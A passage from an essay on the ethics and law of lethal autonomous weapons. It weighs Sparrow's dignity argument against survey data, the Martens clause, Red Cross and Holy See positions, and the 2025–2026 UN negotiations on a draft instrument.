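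A 2021 survey that Dean cites from Human Rights Watch is more useful because it included a question about reasons. About 61 per cent of respondents opposed autonomous weapons, and 66 per cent of those, or about 40 per cent of all respondents, agreed that the weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill. Dean treats this as weak evidence of widespread revulsion. It is even weaker evidence of a shared belief that the weapons disrespect the people they kill, because someone can think the weapons cross a moral line without having any view about the victim's dignity.

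A larger study, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), followed in May. Between late January and early March, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The researchers measured what they call principled opposition by asking how far people agreed with three statements:

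- machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control;
- autonomous weapons violate fundamental ethical norms;
- using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

In a separate set of questions, people rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. All answers were on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives average scores for five of the countries.

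| Country | Machines should never decide on life and death without human control | Lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable | The autonomous defence system is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 6.13 | 5.52 | 3.89 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 5.65 | 4.15 |
| United States | 6.05 | 5.15 | 4.31 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 5.71 | 4.87 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.36 | 5.06 |

The first two columns support Sparrow, since people on average agreed strongly that a human must control decisions about life and death. The last column does not fit the first two very well. The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average score fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom. In Spain, the average respondent thought autonomous weapons were morally unacceptable but rated the defence system as fairly appropriate.

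The wording may explain part of the gap. The question described a defensive system, and "enemy units" could be vehicles, so some people may have pictured something like the Phalanx gun. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition to matter more if the question described an offensive weapon. People may also hold the principle sincerely but relax it when they imagine their own side under attack.

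On either explanation, the convention looks less firm than the one about corpses. It is hard to imagine people in any of these countries rating the mutilation of dead enemies as fairly appropriate. There was also too little agreement about the defence system for a shared understanding. Opinions varied widely, especially in Britain and the United States, and nearly a quarter of British respondents gave the system no rating.

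Jungherr and colleagues also examined which attitudes were associated with support for military AI. Across all six uses, the strongest predictor was belief that AI benefits society, followed by willingness to use military force. Principled opposition had almost no association with support across the six uses, but it did matter in a follow-up analysis of the autonomous defence system alone. There, its standardised association with support was −0.17, compared with 0.74 for belief in AI's benefits. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it deserves a little less confidence than the main results. They conclude that public opinion is likely to constrain fully autonomous killing but not military AI in general.

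Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were more supportive of its military use. They may have reasoned that their own country should not leave a dangerous technology to its enemies. If so, fear of these weapons could increase support for building them, which is a problem for a campaign that relies on alarming the public.

The survey covered only internet users and left out people in active war zones, such as Ukraine. It also left out Russia, Israel and India, which have all resisted a treaty. Sparrow's argument depends partly on whether revulsion is growing or fading, but the survey cannot show this because it questioned people at only one point in time.

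### Whether revulsion would survive a better machine

People may oppose autonomous weapons because they think machines should never kill, or because they expect the machines to kill the wrong people. Only the first kind of opposition supports Sparrow's argument, since the second would disappear if the machines became accurate enough. Jungherr and colleagues measured only opposition on principle. They cite research by Horowitz and Maxey, who found that some people reject these weapons out of moral conviction, while others judge them by the results they expect.

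In Arkin's 2007 survey, far fewer respondents accepted an autonomous robot than a human soldier under the same rules of engagement. This suggests that some of the opposition was not about the rules. But respondents may have doubted that the robot could follow them, so the result is not clear evidence of a moral objection.

An experiment can separate the two by changing only the results of an attack. Researchers might tell one group that soldiers and machines would each kill ten civilians, and another group that soldiers would kill ten and machines none. If opposition to the machines nearly disappeared in the second group, it was mainly about civilian deaths. Testing Sparrow's convention also requires a version in which only enemy soldiers die, because he claims that people see disrespect even when a machine kills a lawful target. If most people thought it made no difference to the sergeant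 whether a pilot or a program had fired the missile, Sparrow's premise would be wrong, even if everyone still worried about robots near civilians.

Neither the nine-country survey nor the question Carpenter asked in 2013 described a weapon with guilt or compassion. If researchers told people that a drone "feels guilt" and opposition fell, the fall might only show that people had imagined a merciful soldier. A fairer test would tell all respondents that Arkin's adaptor switches off weapons after unexpected harm, but use the word "guilt" with only half of them. The difference between the two groups' answers would measure the effect of the word. If most of the public's acceptance came from the word, it would rest on a misunderstanding, and a government should not rely on it as evidence that the weapon was respectful.

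### The Martens clause

Sparrow suggests that the Martens clause could provide the legal basis for a ban. Fyodor Martens, a Russian diplomat and lawyer, proposed the clause at the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It appeals to humanity and public conscience in cases that no treaty covers. It applies to combatants as well as civilians, so it could in principle protect the sergeant.

Lawyers disagree about what the Martens Clause does. On the narrowest reading, it only restates that customary law still applies, so a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty forbids it. Others use the clause as a guide when an existing rule is unclear. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience are sources of law in their own right, so a weapon that offends them is already illegal. Revulsion could outlaw autonomous weapons without a new treaty only on this last reading. On the other two, revulsion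 can at most influence how courts read existing rules or give states a reason to write new ones.

The broad reading of the Martens Clause has had little success against weapons that powerful states want to keep. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which horrify many people, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the court did not find that using nuclear weapons was unlawful in every circumstance. It left open whether a state could lawfully use them in an extreme case of self-defence, when its survival was at stake.

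The clause may also have no gap to fill. A defender of autonomous weapons can say that the rules on distinction and proportionality already cover these weapons, as they cover every other weapon. Critics can reply with good reason that those rules concern whom an army may attack and how much harm it may do, and do not settle whether a machine may make the decision. But Asaro argues that the law already requires a human to make it. If he is right, there is no gap, and a court would not need to consult the public conscience.

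Even a judge who accepted the broad reading would have to find out what the public conscience dictates. Surveys are one kind of evidence, and recent ones show clearer support for human control over killing than for a ban on every autonomous weapon. But polls record people's answers to a question that many have never considered, which is not quite what "conscience" usually means. The judge could also consider the positions of governments and moral institutions as evidence.

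### The Red Cross and the Holy See

The International Committee of the Red Cross has asked states for a treaty that would protect soldiers as well as civilians from autonomous weapons. In a working paper for the last round of expert talks in August and September 2026, the ICRC (2026) recommended keeping everything in the experts' draft and adding a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not a lorry that the enemy is using.

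When the Red Cross first proposed a ban on attacks on people by autonomous weapons, in 2021, it gave ethical reasons as well as the need to protect civilians and soldiers who are out of the fight. It had earlier argued that how a person comes to be killed matters morally, as well as whether they are killed. That argument is close to the dignity objection, and the proposed ban would have protected the sergeant at his depot.

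The Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not protect everyone whom the dignity objection covers. An autonomous weapon could still attack a tank and kill the four people inside without anyone having considered them individually. The distinction between targeting people and targeting tanks is easier to defend on practical grounds, because tanks are easier to recognise than combatants and few civilians drive them. A philosopher might add that a weapon built to find tanks does not sort people into those to kill and those to leave alone, which is what many find repellent. That difference is real, though it probably matters little to the tank's crew.

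The Holy See was among 40 countries that Human Rights Watch listed in 2021 as supporting new international law on these weapons. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He was not reporting public opinion, and the Church would presumably keep its position if the polls changed. Sparrow's fallback argument, however, depends on public opinion. A committed opponent of these weapons may find it odd to be told that they are disrespectful because many people dislike them, when she dislikes them because she thinks they are disrespectful.

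### What the experts' draft contains

States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of governmental experts spent three years working out the elements of a possible new agreement. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's draft as it stood on 18 December, repeats the Martens clause almost word for word but does not contain the word "dignity".

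The draft mentions ethics once, where it says that states should make sure people operate these weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and with "due regard for ethical considerations". It does not specify what those considerations are. A government could comply by asking either whether an attack respects its target or whether it would kill fewer people than the alternatives.

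The draft requires human judgement and control to ensure that autonomous weapons comply with international law. It also prohibits weapons that are indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering, have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit, or cannot otherwise comply with the law. An accurate weapon that killed only enemy soldiers, and killed them quickly, could pass all of these tests. Asaro, by contrast, thinks that the target is owed a human decision even when a machine would reach the same lawful result.

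One measure, under which states should restrict autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, would protect the sergeant more. If people do not count as objects, the aircraft should not have been sent to hunt soldiers. But the measure's stated purpose is to reduce the danger to civilians, so it would protect the sergeant only incidentally, much as standing near a landmark protected the soldiers at the funeral in Arkin's simulation.

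The draft is also relevant to the view that the machine is the killer. Under its terms, the law of war binds states and individuals, not machines, and nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. This is a sensible rule for courts because it settles who has to answer for a death, but that person may never have given the victim any thought.

Under the opening terms of the provisional draft, no part was agreed until every part was. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told a preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister had announced the agreement of 128 states. The experts left open whether the elements should become binding law.

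### The November 2026 conference

That question went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva. In August, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding agreement. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

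The conference decides by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported that the conference settled on the word "develop" in the mandate after some delegations objected to "negotiate". The experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, Anews reported. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said the way to a binding agreement was "still open". Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity.

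At the previous review conference, in December 2021, states agreed only to consider proposals over ten days of meetings the following year, after Russia, the United States, India and Israel had blocked negotiations, according to Human Rights Watch.

The dispute in November was about whether new rules should be legally binding, and the reports do not describe an argument over dignity. A government that wants to keep its options open can oppose a binding treaty without defending killing by machine. Supporters of a treaty have reason to choose arguments that their opponents also accept, and all the governments involved accept the law of war. Baker noted that China's earlier submissions left dignity out. A text that needs the consent of 128 states is therefore likely to treat ethics as the December draft did, in a phrase that each state can interpret in its own way.

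The conference's president expected the coming work to clarify which weapons international humanitarian law allows states to prohibit and which they can only regulate. If the experts divide the subject this way, revulsion will matter mostly through the Martens clause, and states that dislike the clause's broad reading can refuse to apply it.

Campaigners have more support outside the convention. The Red Cross pointed to a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. This is probably better evidence of a shared understanding than any of the surveys, though governments vote for many reasons and these states called for negotiations, not a ban on killing by machine. Human Rights Watch has long suggested that willing states could write a treaty on their own, as they did for antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions.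 Such a treaty could mention dignity and forbid autonomous attacks on people outright. It would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, but Sparrow could hope that it would help sustain the revulsion in countries that stayed out.
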